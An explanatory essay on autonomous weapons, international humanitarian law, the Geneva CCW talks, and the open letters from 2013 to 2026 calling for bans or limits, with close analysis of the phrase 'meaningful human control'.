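# Open letters for a ban on autonomous weapons, and what "meaningful human control" requires

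## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the campaign against them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People build it, choose what it will react to and switch it on, but nobody picks out the particular truck or soldier that it hits. In 1907 governments agreed limits on one crude kind, the sea mine that explodes on contact. Newer kinds combine cheap drones with software that recognises objects in video. Since 2013 scientists, company founders, Nobel laureates and campaign groups have signed open letters to call for limits on such weapons. Signatories of the best-known letter, from July 2015, called for a ban on those "beyond meaningful human control". Diplomats have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the name lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but have not agreed what meaningful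 human control consists of.

### How an autonomous weapon finds and attacks a target

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy supply trucks on a stretch of road and has a small quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, that carries an explosive charge. Before launch, a technician loads a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target. The profile might combine the outline of one model of military truck seen from above with the heat of a running engine. The commander also limits the weapon to, say, ten kilometres of road and forty minutes in the air. After the operator launches it, the quadcopter flies up and down the road while its software compares data from its camera and heat sensor with the profile. When something matches closely enough, the quadcopter dives on it and explodes.

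Nobody at launch knew which truck that would be, or where on the road it would be, or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation with an official role as guardian of the law of war, puts this at the centre of its definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) distinguishes these weapons by the fact that, after a person activates them, sensor readings and a generalised profile trigger the strike. The profile describes a class of things, and the sensors may not detect whether a given member of that class is an enemy truck that afternoon.

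A weapon can fit the definition without using artificial intelligence. A landmine fits, with a pressure plate as its sensor and a weight as its target profile. So do the rapid-firing guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship, and some loitering munitions, flying weapons that circle an area searching for a target and then dive on it. A drone that steers itself to a target chosen by a person does not fit, because only its navigation is autonomous. States dispute the limits of the definition.

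Most autonomous weapons are currently used more narrowly than the quadcopter. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did to civilians led to treaties against them. The ICRC is worried that armed forces are moving away from these practices, towards more kinds of targets and places.

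### Three degrees of human involvement

The same quadcopter can run in three ways. In the first, the software marks a truck on the operator's screen, and the quadcopter attacks only if the operator approves. Engineers and lawyers call this having a human *in the loop*. In the second, the screen shows which truck the quadcopter is about to attack, and the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. The human is then *on the loop*. In the third, the operator has no part after launch, perhaps because the enemy is jamming the radio link. The human is then *out of the loop*. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early report calling for a ban, sorted robotic weapons into these three groups.

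Only the quadcopter that waits for approval is clearly not an autonomous weapon. The veto case is harder, but opponents in the debate are surprisingly close on it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the American definition, which expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) also calls some of these weapons "fully autonomous", namely those where the human on the loop has such limited supervision that they are in effect out of the loop. For example, an operator who is watching twenty quadcopters and gets four seconds' warning has little practical chance to use the veto.

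American policy does not forbid the third arrangement, though people often assume it does. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the human-in-the-loop requirement a myth. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that designs let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, before development and again before fielding. The directive waives that approval for some supervised weapons, such as those that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against incoming missiles and other objects.

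Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* objects that people use phrases such as "appropriate human judgment" and "meaningful human control" interchangeably, although some describe technical capacity and others military policy. Terms such as "in the loop" instead describe who can operate which controls and when. An operator who approves every attack without looking is in the loop, but few would call that meaningful control. A commander who launches a weapon at a lone warship in an empty sea may have a good deal of control over what happens, even without being able to recall it.

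### What the law of war requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon, although it does not mention them by name. Three of its rules matter most here.

*Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon designed to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians fleeing the fighting may be driving trucks of the same shape, and a truck the soldiers have taken over is a lawful target only while it serves them, so its status can change within a day. Tanks and warships are easier cases because they are military by nature and remain so. People are the hardest case because the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and sensor data can look much the same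 for a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to raise it.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the civilian harm that the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". No formula converts one into the other, so somebody has to judge. Suppose the quadcopter's truck is a genuine army truck, alone on the road at noon. Destroying it then may be lawful. Half an hour later the driver stops in a crowded market, where the blast would kill a dozen shoppers, and the advantage of removing one supply truck hardly justifies that. The truck matches the profile equally well both times. The military advantage can change too, because a truck matters less once the front has shifted. A commander who does not know where or when the strike will come has to estimate both the harm and the advantage in advance.

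*Precautions in attack* are steps to limit civilian harm: checking the target, choosing a suitable weapon, giving a warning where circumstances allow, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If the operator sees on the video feed that children are climbing out of the truck, the operator must do everything feasible to stop the quadcopter. Stopping it is possible only if the designers included a way to do so and the radio link still works. The ICRC argues that an attacker cannot use the weapon's speed or design as an excuse. If a remotely piloted drone is available and would let someone look first, the rule may require the commander to use it instead. But "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so a commander facing heavy jamming could argue that a precaution was not feasible.

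All three duties fall on people. Treaty law addresses some of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC adds that states and armed groups are abstract entities that can follow the law only through human decisions and actions. A weapon cannot owe a duty or be tried for breaching one. The ICRC also objects to talk of a weapon's "decision" to attack, because a person made the decision to launch. Governments have partly agreed on this. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running record of the Geneva talks, shows that the expert group accepted in 2019 that human judgement is essential to lawful use. The chair's summary for 2020 suggested, as a possible basis for consensus, that IHL binds states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not machines", but the group could not agree on a substantive report that year.

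If the legal duties fall on people and no one acts after launch, they must make the legal judgments before launch. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that others define an attack differently. On its reading, the commander must be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any moment of its flight, would be lawful. That is manageable for a weapon that spends forty minutes over an empty road, but close to impossible for one that spends two days over a city.

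Governments can accept that people carry the duties and still disagree about whether new law is needed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that at the Geneva conference of November 2026, Russia held that existing law already governs these weapons and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The ICRC and most of the governments taking part wanted new binding rules. The ICRC's best argument for them is that states derive different limits from existing law, even though it believes careful lawyers could derive many of the limits it wants. A commander may therefore launch an attack that their own army considers lawful but another army's lawyers would forbid.

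### The CCW and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. The convention itself is a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on particular types of weapon, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A rule on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states parties agreed in November 2013 to hold a first meeting of experts. They held one informal meeting a year from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. Despite its name, the GGE is as much a meeting of diplomats as of experts. States outside the convention, international organisations and campaign groups may attend.

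The CCW works by consensus, so a single state party can block a proposal without offering an alternative. Supporters therefore soften their text in advance, and the bargaining moves to single words. The GGE's mandate for 2024 and 2025 was to formulate elements of "an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a phrase that both a government seeking a treaty and a government seeking none could accept. A government that agrees to discussions can still block negotiations, and one that agrees to negotiations can still block adoption of the result. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), written for a newsletter that favours a treaty, describes the outcome of this process as a lowest common denominator. In November 2026, American and Russian opposition was enough to keep a treaty mandate out of the final document.

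The consensus rule has a serious defence. A ban that the major military powers reject does not bind the armies most likely to field the weapons, and consensus keeps those powers in the negotiations. It also worked in 1995, when the CCW's members banned blinding lasers before any army had used them. But the members only restricted mines, in 1980 and again in 1996. Most governments judged the restrictions too weak, and in 1997 they banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty outside the CCW. Although several major powers never joined that treaty, the number of mine victims fell steeply.

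### The campaigners

A roboticist, a physicist and two philosophers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. It was the first group devoted to autonomous weapons, and is a small network of academics that supplies technical and ethical arguments to diplomats and other campaigners.

Human Rights Watch, a research and advocacy organisation based in New York, brought autonomous weapons to wider public attention with *Losing Humanity* in November 2012. Two days after the report appeared, the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive on the subject. Human Rights Watch publishes legal studies of these weapons with the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School.

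Article 36, a British group that specialises in the wording of weapons law, coined the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether they could use a new weapon lawfully.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of these and many other organisations, began in April 2013 with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. It lobbies governments and tracks their positions; by its count, 98 states supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument during the November 2026 conference. The coalition's *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) presents a ban on autonomous weapons that target people as a central issue in the talks. The ICRC is not a member and does not describe itself as a campaigner, but it asks for the same ban and renewed its call for binding rules after the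 November conference (ICRC, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, was the newest of these groups. It is an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, and was co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark. While the other groups had lawyers and disarmament specialists, the institute had contacts among the people building AI and used them to gather signatures for the July 2015 letter.

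### What the 2015 sentence leaves open

That letter asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Anyone turning the phrase into a rule must first compare it with the other letters, whose signatories did not all ask for the same thing. A treaty drafter must then decide which weapons the ban covers, and whether limiting it to "offensive" weapons would permit a gun that shoots down missiles, or the quadcopter if its owner is defending a border. Next, the drafter must define control by specifying what the operator has to know and be able to do in response. A commander needs to know when to exercise that control, and whether an attack must be as narrow as ten kilometres and forty minutes or whether a hundred kilometres and a week would also be acceptable.

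Someone must test whether a weapon's operator really has control or only appears to. Investigators face the same problem with weapons that armies have already used, often with little evidence of what the operator saw. Diplomats have to find wording that governments will adopt, in a forum where one objection can block agreement. Weapon reviewers, military record-keepers and software suppliers then have to put that wording into practice. The signatories of the open letters might also ask whether their demands have changed what governments and armies do.

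## Reading the open letters: what each one asks for

Only the three earliest open letters, from 2013 to 2015, call for a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2017 a group of company founders asked for protection without specifying what kind, and in 2018 more than two thousand people made a promise about their own work. In 2026 staff at Google and OpenAI asked their employers to turn down particular contracts. The founders' letter was publicized as a call for a ban, although the word "ban" does not appear in it, so headlines are a poor guide to what the letters request.

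### Three calls for a ban

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control collected the first set of signatures. *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (Sharkey, 2013) announced 272 of them on 16 October 2013, including that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern machine learning. The signatories wanted governments to prohibit the development and deployment of weapons that make the decision to apply violent force autonomously. Their main argument, in the text Sauer posted for the group in *The Scientists’ Call* (2012), was that they saw no clear scientific evidence that robot weapons could identify targets accurately, understand a situation or judge proportionality, either then or in the foreseeable future. That argument weakens as sensors and software improve, but the last line of the call does not depend on it. There the signatories held that decisions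 about applying violent force "must not be delegated to machines".

They objected in particular to robots that fire "without a human effectively in the decision loop". The word *effectively* extends the objection to robots whose operator approves every attack without looking.

Next, twenty Nobel Peace Prize laureates (fourteen people and six organisations) issued a joint statement on 12 May 2014, the day before the CCW's first meeting on autonomous weapons. They released it through the coalition then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Jody Williams, who won the prize in 1997 for work against landmines, delivered it to the diplomats. In the full text, reproduced in Afri's *Nobel Peace Laureates Call for Preemptive Ban on Autonomous Weapons*, the laureates back the coalition's goal of a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons" that could select and attack targets on their own.

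The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots added the phrase "meaningful human control" after the laureates wrote their statement. Its *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014) describes the statement as a call to ban weapons that could select and attack targets "without meaningful human control". The laureates' own words cover every weapon that picks its targets, while the paraphrase could exempt a weapon whose commander keeps enough control by other means.

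The Future of Life Institute released the best-known letter, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The text has no addressee, but Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales who helped to organise it, presented it in The Conversation that day as an appeal to the United Nations. The letter starts from the usual definition of autonomous weapons and gives the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet preset criteria. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions". It defines neither "offensive" nor "meaningful human control".

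The number of signatories to this letter depends on the date and on who is counted. The letter had about 1,500 signatures at its release and more than 17,000 a week later. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) afterwards circulated a list of 20,171 signatories, of whom 2,981, or about one in seven, were AI or robotics researchers. An update to the campaign's *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) put the number of researchers at 3,037 by January 2016. The institute's page showed 34,378 signatures of all kinds in May 2026. The larger totals are therefore better evidence of public support than of expert opinion, although the number of researchers who signed is still large.

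### Protection, and a personal promise

In August 2017 Walsh gathered signatures from founders of robotics and AI companies for a letter to the CCW. The first meeting of the new Group of Governmental Experts had just been cancelled because a few states had not paid their UN contributions. IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* counted 116 founders from 26 countries. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017), listed Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind among them.

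In both headlines, the founders ask for a ban. Fortune (2017) noticed that only the press release did so, and that the letter was more cautious. In Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders urge governments to look for ways to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, and then "implore" them "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers". A treaty would meet that request, but export controls or a code of conduct might too. The founders also set no standard of human control. They come closest when they warn that these weapons would let wars run "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend".

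The letter's vagueness may have helped it attract signatures, because a founder with doubts about a ban could still sign a plea for protection. UNSW's *Open Letter to UN* gives a later count of 137 founders from 28 countries and presents the letter as the first joint stance by AI and robotics companies. Only one company, Clearpath Robotics of Canada, had formally called for a ban before.

A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) included a commitment that did not need governments. Its signatories called for "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against lethal autonomous weapons. Since none existed, they also promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. When the institute announced the pledge on 18 July 2018, more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals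 had signed it (Future of Life Institute, 2018). The total stood at 5,218 in August 2026. Signatories include Google DeepMind and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research.

A promise like this takes effect at once, and no delegation in Geneva can block it. But it binds only the people who sign, and nobody checks whether they keep it. It is also harder to keep than it looks, because an engineer who signs can easily refuse to build the truck-hunting quadcopter but may already have written image-recognition software that anyone can download. It is unclear from the pledge whether that counts as support.

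The pledge is stricter about the weapons themselves than the 2015 letter. It has no exception for defensive weapons and does not mention meaningful human control, so a signatory could not defend a weapon by arguing that its commander kept control of it. The signatories held that people must never leave a decision to kill to a machine.

In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, jointly appealed to governments to agree on a binding treaty by 2026. They wanted it to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and restrict the others, including by limiting their targets and where and for how long an army may use them. The Secretary-General and the ICRC president renewed the appeal in August 2026, a few months before the deadline, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported it under the headline "A Moral Red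 Line".

### Contracts as the target

By 2026 some of the people who build AI were trying to influence their employers' contracts rather than the United Nations. In February the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was pressing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to drop its limits on military use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Employees of two rivals, Google and OpenAI, then signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" because they had read that the department was asking their own companies to agree to what Anthropic had refused.

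Google and OpenAI employees asked their leaders to keep refusing permission to use the companies' models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported just over 200 signatures on 26 February. The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* reported 691 from Google and 96 from OpenAI on 2 March, and Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. Many signed anonymously. Based on the staff numbers in Axios, about one in 290 employees at Google's parent company and about one in a hundred at OpenAI had signed by 2 March.

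*Oversight* is a weaker word than *control*. An operator watching twenty quadcopters, with four seconds to stop each attack, oversees them in some sense. The employees were taking sides in a dispute and didn't need to define the term, but a company that put it into a contract would. Anthropic also worded its own limit conditionally, arguing that fully autonomous weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". This resembles the doubt of 2013 and leaves open the possibility that such weapons could become acceptable once the guardrails exist, which the 2018 pledge, taken literally, does not allow.

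Several other letters came out of the same dispute. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines*, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, to ask for the same two limits on the company's Gemini model. Unions and worker groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft also urged those companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports. But *An open letter to the Department of War and Congress*, from founders and investors, objected to the government's retaliation against a company, not to weapons, so its signatures should be counted separately.

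On 27 April more than 600 Google employees went further, urging their CEO to reject a contract that Google was negotiating to supply Gemini for classified military work. According to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), the letter's organisers said Google had proposed contract language to keep the model out of autonomous weapons "without appropriate human control". They thought this language was unenforceable because Pentagon policy forbids outsiders to impose controls on its AI systems. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* explains that Google also could not see what anyone asked Gemini to do on the Pentagon's classified networks, because they are cut off from the internet.

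The employees therefore asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to "reject any classified workloads". They named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance among their worries, but Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) quotes them as adding that the concern "extends beyond" these. This is the bluntest demand in any of the letters, and it would stop Gemini from summarising a classified budget as well as from choosing a target. But the reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, because a condition about human control does little for a supplier who cannot tell whether the customer keeps it.

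### The Rome Declaration

More than a dozen Nobel laureates signed the Rome Declaration on 16 July 2026, according to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026). The full text, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), uses the words "meaningful human control" about nuclear weapons and calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It does not name autonomous weapons, though its general request for restraint in AI's "most destabilizing applications" might cover them. Campaigners therefore cannot fairly count the declaration as support for a ban.

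Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that participants kept returning to the same question of what meaningful human control could mean when AI affects the information people rely on. Their case was easier in one respect, because a nuclear launch involves a final decision that the law can reserve for a person. The last human decision about the quadcopter is to launch it, before anyone knows the target.

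### The letters side by side

| Letter | Organised by | Addressed to | Action demanded | Weapons named | Words on human control | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing experts' call, October 2013 | International Committee for Robot Arms Control | Nobody named | Ban on development and deployment | Weapons that decide autonomously to apply violent force | "without a human effectively in the decision loop" | 272 (16 October 2013; Sharkey) |
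| Nobel peace laureates' statement, May 2014 | Laureates, with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Nobody named; Williams delivered it to the CCW meeting | Pre-emptive ban | "fully autonomous weapons" | "without human intervention" | 20 (12 May 2014; Campaign to Stop Killer Robots) |
| Autonomous weapons letter, July 2015 | Future of Life Institute and Toby Walsh | Nobody named; the UN, according to Walsh | Ban | "offensive autonomous weapons" | "beyond meaningful human control" | 20,171 (2015; Campaign to Stop Killer Robots); 34,378 (May 2026; Future of Life Institute) |
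| Company founders' letter, August 2017 | Toby Walsh | CCW member states | "find a way to protect us all" | Lethal autonomous weapons | None | 116 (August 2017; IEEE Spectrum); 137 (later, undated; UNSW) |
| Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, July 2018 | Future of Life Institute | Governments, companies and individuals | Personal promise to take no part; laws against the weapons | Lethal autonomous weapons | Life-taking decisions "never" for a machine | 160+ organisations and 2,400 people (18 July 2018; Future of Life Institute); 5,218 in all (August 2026; Future of Life Institute) |
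| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Organisers outside the AI companies | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms | AI models used for "autonomously killing people" | "without human oversight" | 200+ (26 February 2026; Axios); nearly 900 (10 March 2026; Nolan) |
| Google employees' letter, April 2026 | Google employees | Sundar Pichai | Refusal of all classified work | Lethal autonomous weapons, among other uses | Refusal of the work instead of a standard of control | 600+ (27 April 2026; AFP) |
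| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | Governments, AI developers and others | Treaty on AI in nuclear command | Nuclear weapons only | "meaningful human control", for nuclear systems | More than a dozen laureates (16 July 2026; Diaz-Maurin) |

### Two readings of the 2015 sentence

The demand in the July 2015 letter is "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". A lawyer would want to know what purpose the phrase "beyond meaningful human control" serves.

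The words "beyond meaningful human control" may narrow the ban to only some offensive autonomous weapons, just as a ban on dogs without leads still allows dogs on leads. Or they may describe all autonomous weapons. On this reading, every such weapon is beyond meaningful human control because nobody picks the individual target, and the phrase gives the reason for the ban. Similarly, a ban on deadly nerve gas would be understood to cover all nerve gas.

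Suppose an army uses the truck-hunting quadcopter to attack, which makes it offensive on any definition. If it flies over ten kilometres of empty road for forty minutes, the commander has a decent case under the narrowing reading that the weapon is under meaningful control and therefore lawful. Under the descriptive reading it is illegal, because software rather than a person chose the truck. The same is true of a weapon launched at a lone warship in an empty sea. If the quadcopter instead spends two days over a city, the ban covers it under both readings.

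Under either reading, the ban would not cover a drone whose operator approves every attack without looking, because a drone that waits for approval is not an autonomous weapon. The scientists' 2013 letter came closer to covering this case with its wording about a human "effectively" in the loop.

Grammar allows both readings. The narrowing one is plausible because the organisers could have stopped at "weapons" if they meant all of them, and lawyers usually assume that the words in a rule have some effect. But an open letter is not a statute, and people involved in the campaign seem to have read the phrase as description. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay by a campaign member published a week after the release, says the signatories want a ban on such offensive weapons, "which could target and fire weapons without meaningful human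 control". The comma and the "which" make this a description of all such weapons. Walsh left the phrase out when he summed up the demand in The Conversation as "ban offensive autonomous weapons".

The letter's argument also favours the descriptive reading. The signatories feared that factories would turn out these weapons cheaply and that the weapons would then spread. Control in the narrowing sense depends on how a commander uses a weapon, so the same quadcopter could be lawful over the empty road and unlawful over the city. A ban of that kind regulates use, so factories could go on making quadcopters by the thousand. A warlord who bought them would be unlikely to keep to the forty-minute limit, so the ban has to cover the weapon itself to stop the spread.

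The broader ban would also prohibit a weapon aimed at a lone warship, to which there is little humanitarian objection. Someone who signed mainly to protect civilians could reasonably have meant the narrower ban. The more than thirty thousand signatories presumably include many supporters of each version.

### The arms race argument

The 2015 letter mentions the usual arguments for and against autonomous weapons, such as that they spare soldiers' lives but make it easier to go to war, then sets them aside. Its "key question" is whether to start a global AI arms race. It argues that the weapons are feasible within years, and that if any major military power pushes ahead with them, a race is "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Some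 would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The letter considers the weapons well suited to assassination, subduing a population or killing the members of one ethnic group.

The computing experts behind the 2013 call worried that machines would be bad at telling people apart, whereas the 2015 letter's example of a weapon that kills only one ethnic group requires a machine that is good at it. Better software therefore answers much of the 2013 argument but strengthens the 2015 one, which is a reason to treat them separately even though many of the same people signed both.

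The argument is weakest at the end, where the signatories move from the danger of an arms race to the claim that a ban should prevent it. *A Few Thoughts on “Killer Robots”*, a post on the roboticist's blog Robotistry, breaks down the final sentence and readily agrees that an arms race is a bad idea and that someone should prevent it. One can accept both points and still doubt that a ban would work. The signatories pointed out, as precedents, that chemists and biologists had supported successful prohibitions on chemical and biological weapons, and that physicists had supported the treaties against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. But their own argument partly undercuts these precedents. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, whereas autonomous weapons can be built from cheap parts and ordinary software, which makes them likely to spread and a ban on them hard to enforce.

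### Ackerman's objection and the reply

Evan Ackerman, the robotics editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, made this objection within days of the release, in an article entitled "We Should Not Ban 'Killer Robots,' and Here's Why". Ackerman had already opposed a pre-emptive ban in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, a response to the report that Human Rights Watch published in 2012. In the new article, Ackerman argued first that no ban would mean anything to the people most interested in building the weapons, as Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* summarises it. Ackerman then argued that the better question was "Could autonomous armed robots perform better than armed humans in combat", with fewer casualties as a result. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes this passage and disagrees with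 it. Ackerman concluded that "What we really need is a way of making autonomous armed robots ethical", which Siegel (2015) reproduced in *Evan Ackerman*.

Walsh had conceded much of the first point on the day of the release. Walsh wrote in The Conversation that a ban would not stop the technology, since a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon. It would not stop terrorists from trying either, but they would have to develop the weapons themselves because nobody would be selling any, and the stigma would probably keep conventional armies from using them. Walsh gave the example of blinding lasers, which no arms manufacturer sells for use against soldiers, even though surgeons use much the same technology to correct eyesight.

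The two sides agreed that somebody in a garage could build an autonomous weapon, but disagreed about how much that matters. It doesn't matter much for the arms race argument. The signatories feared that these weapons would become as common as Kalashnikovs, which would take factories, supply chains and customers with budgets, all of which a treaty can restrict. The letter did not promise to prevent every attack, so Ackerman's objection does not defeat it.

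The laser precedent is weaker than Walsh made it sound, however. A factory has no innocent reason to mass-produce lasers for blinding soldiers, but it has many to mass-produce quadcopters, and the 2015 signatories expressly excluded remotely piloted drones from their ban. A buyer could legally acquire ten thousand of those drones and add autonomy later. Walsh's remark about a few lines of code weakens the case for a ban here, since it implies that adding autonomy is easy. A ban would slow the spread of autonomous weapons considerably if the software is hard to write and armies guard it closely, but if anyone can download it, the ban's main remaining effect would be to stigmatize the weapons.

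Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, answered Ackerman in IEEE Spectrum together with Tegmark and Walsh. On the second point, they argued that it is inconsistent to claim that trained soldiers break the law of war so often that robots would do better, while assuming that dictators and terrorists would obey it so faithfully that they would never misuse the robots. Ackerman's remedy has a similar problem. If governments cannot stop people from building autonomous weapons, it is hard to see how they would get those people to make the weapons ethical.

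Ackerman's question about performance still deserves an answer. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, supported him in the same magazine. Georgia Tech (2015) summarises Arkin's argument that such systems might cause fewer civilian casualties than human soldiers do, so a call for an outright ban is premature. If he is right, more civilians would die under a ban in wars where disciplined armies would have used the better weapon. But total casualties could rise even if each attack harmed fewer civilians. If an autonomous weapon harmed half as many civilians per attack, and armies launched three times as many attacks because their own soldiers were safe, civilian harm would rise by half. Nobody had the figures in 2015, and the two sides were partly arguing about different quantities, harm per attack and total harm.

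Other critics were harsher. The philosopher Jai Galliott called the letter "misguided" and "reckless" and recommended welcoming the weapons. Walsh (2015) replied in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*. Sam Wallace, a former US army officer, thought the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". In *Wallace defends AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) announced another joint response with Russell and Walsh and thanked Wallace for arguing openly.

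The letter's claim that a race becomes virtually inevitable if *any* major military power pushes ahead may be a bigger problem for a ban than anything in Ackerman's article. If the claim is true, a treaty that one such power refuses to join will not prevent the race, however many other states sign. The treaty against anti-personnel mines did a great deal of good even though several major powers did not join. But an army does not need mines just because its enemy has them, whereas an army that faces thousands of autonomous drones may well conclude that it needs them too.

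## Deciding which weapons a ban covers

The signatories of the 2015 letter asked for a ban on everything their sentence describes, so any weapon they wanted to spare had to fall outside the description. Most governments in the Geneva talks instead describe a broad class of weapons, then prohibit some and attach conditions to the rest. Campaigners call this the two-tier approach, and Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) treats it as the predominant one. A drafter who follows it can use a wide description, because a weapon that fits the description may still be lawful. France reminded the other delegations in August 2026 that international humanitarian law would still govern a weapon outside the description, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic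 transcript of the debate.

Delegations still fought over the description word by word, because any new rule would apply only to the weapons inside it.

### What makes a system autonomous

The GGE calls its description a characterisation, to keep it distinct from a final legal definition. In September 2025 the draft by the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, covered systems able to "select and engage" a target, and a few delegations wanted to put back the word "identify". Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that delegations meant different things by the word. Some meant recognising an object that matches the target profile, which the truck-hunting quadcopter does every time it attacks. Others meant drawing up the profile, which a technician does for the quadcopter before launch. Under the second meaning, requiring a system to "identify" targets would exclude the quadcopter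 and many other weapons from the class.

The word returned in the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), but with a subparagraph that keeps a system in the class even if a person sets its target parameters. The group then changed four parts of the main sentence and, on 4 September 2026, adopted it as paragraph 25 of its report. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, reproduces and criticises the adopted text.

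| Part of the sentence | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How weapons and components belong together | "functionally integrated" | "operating together" |
| Test of autonomy | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Effect | Not mentioned | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Human role | No intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |

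"Can" and "is capable of" mean much the same, but delegations cared about the wording because some governments wanted a test of purpose instead. China proposed to cover only a system "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Otherwise, it argued, equipment for marking targets or lighting up a battlefield might count as a lethal weapon, because in extreme circumstances it could hit and kill somebody. In den Bosch replied that armies often use weapons for something other than their designers' purpose, citing the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be an excellent anti-tank gun.

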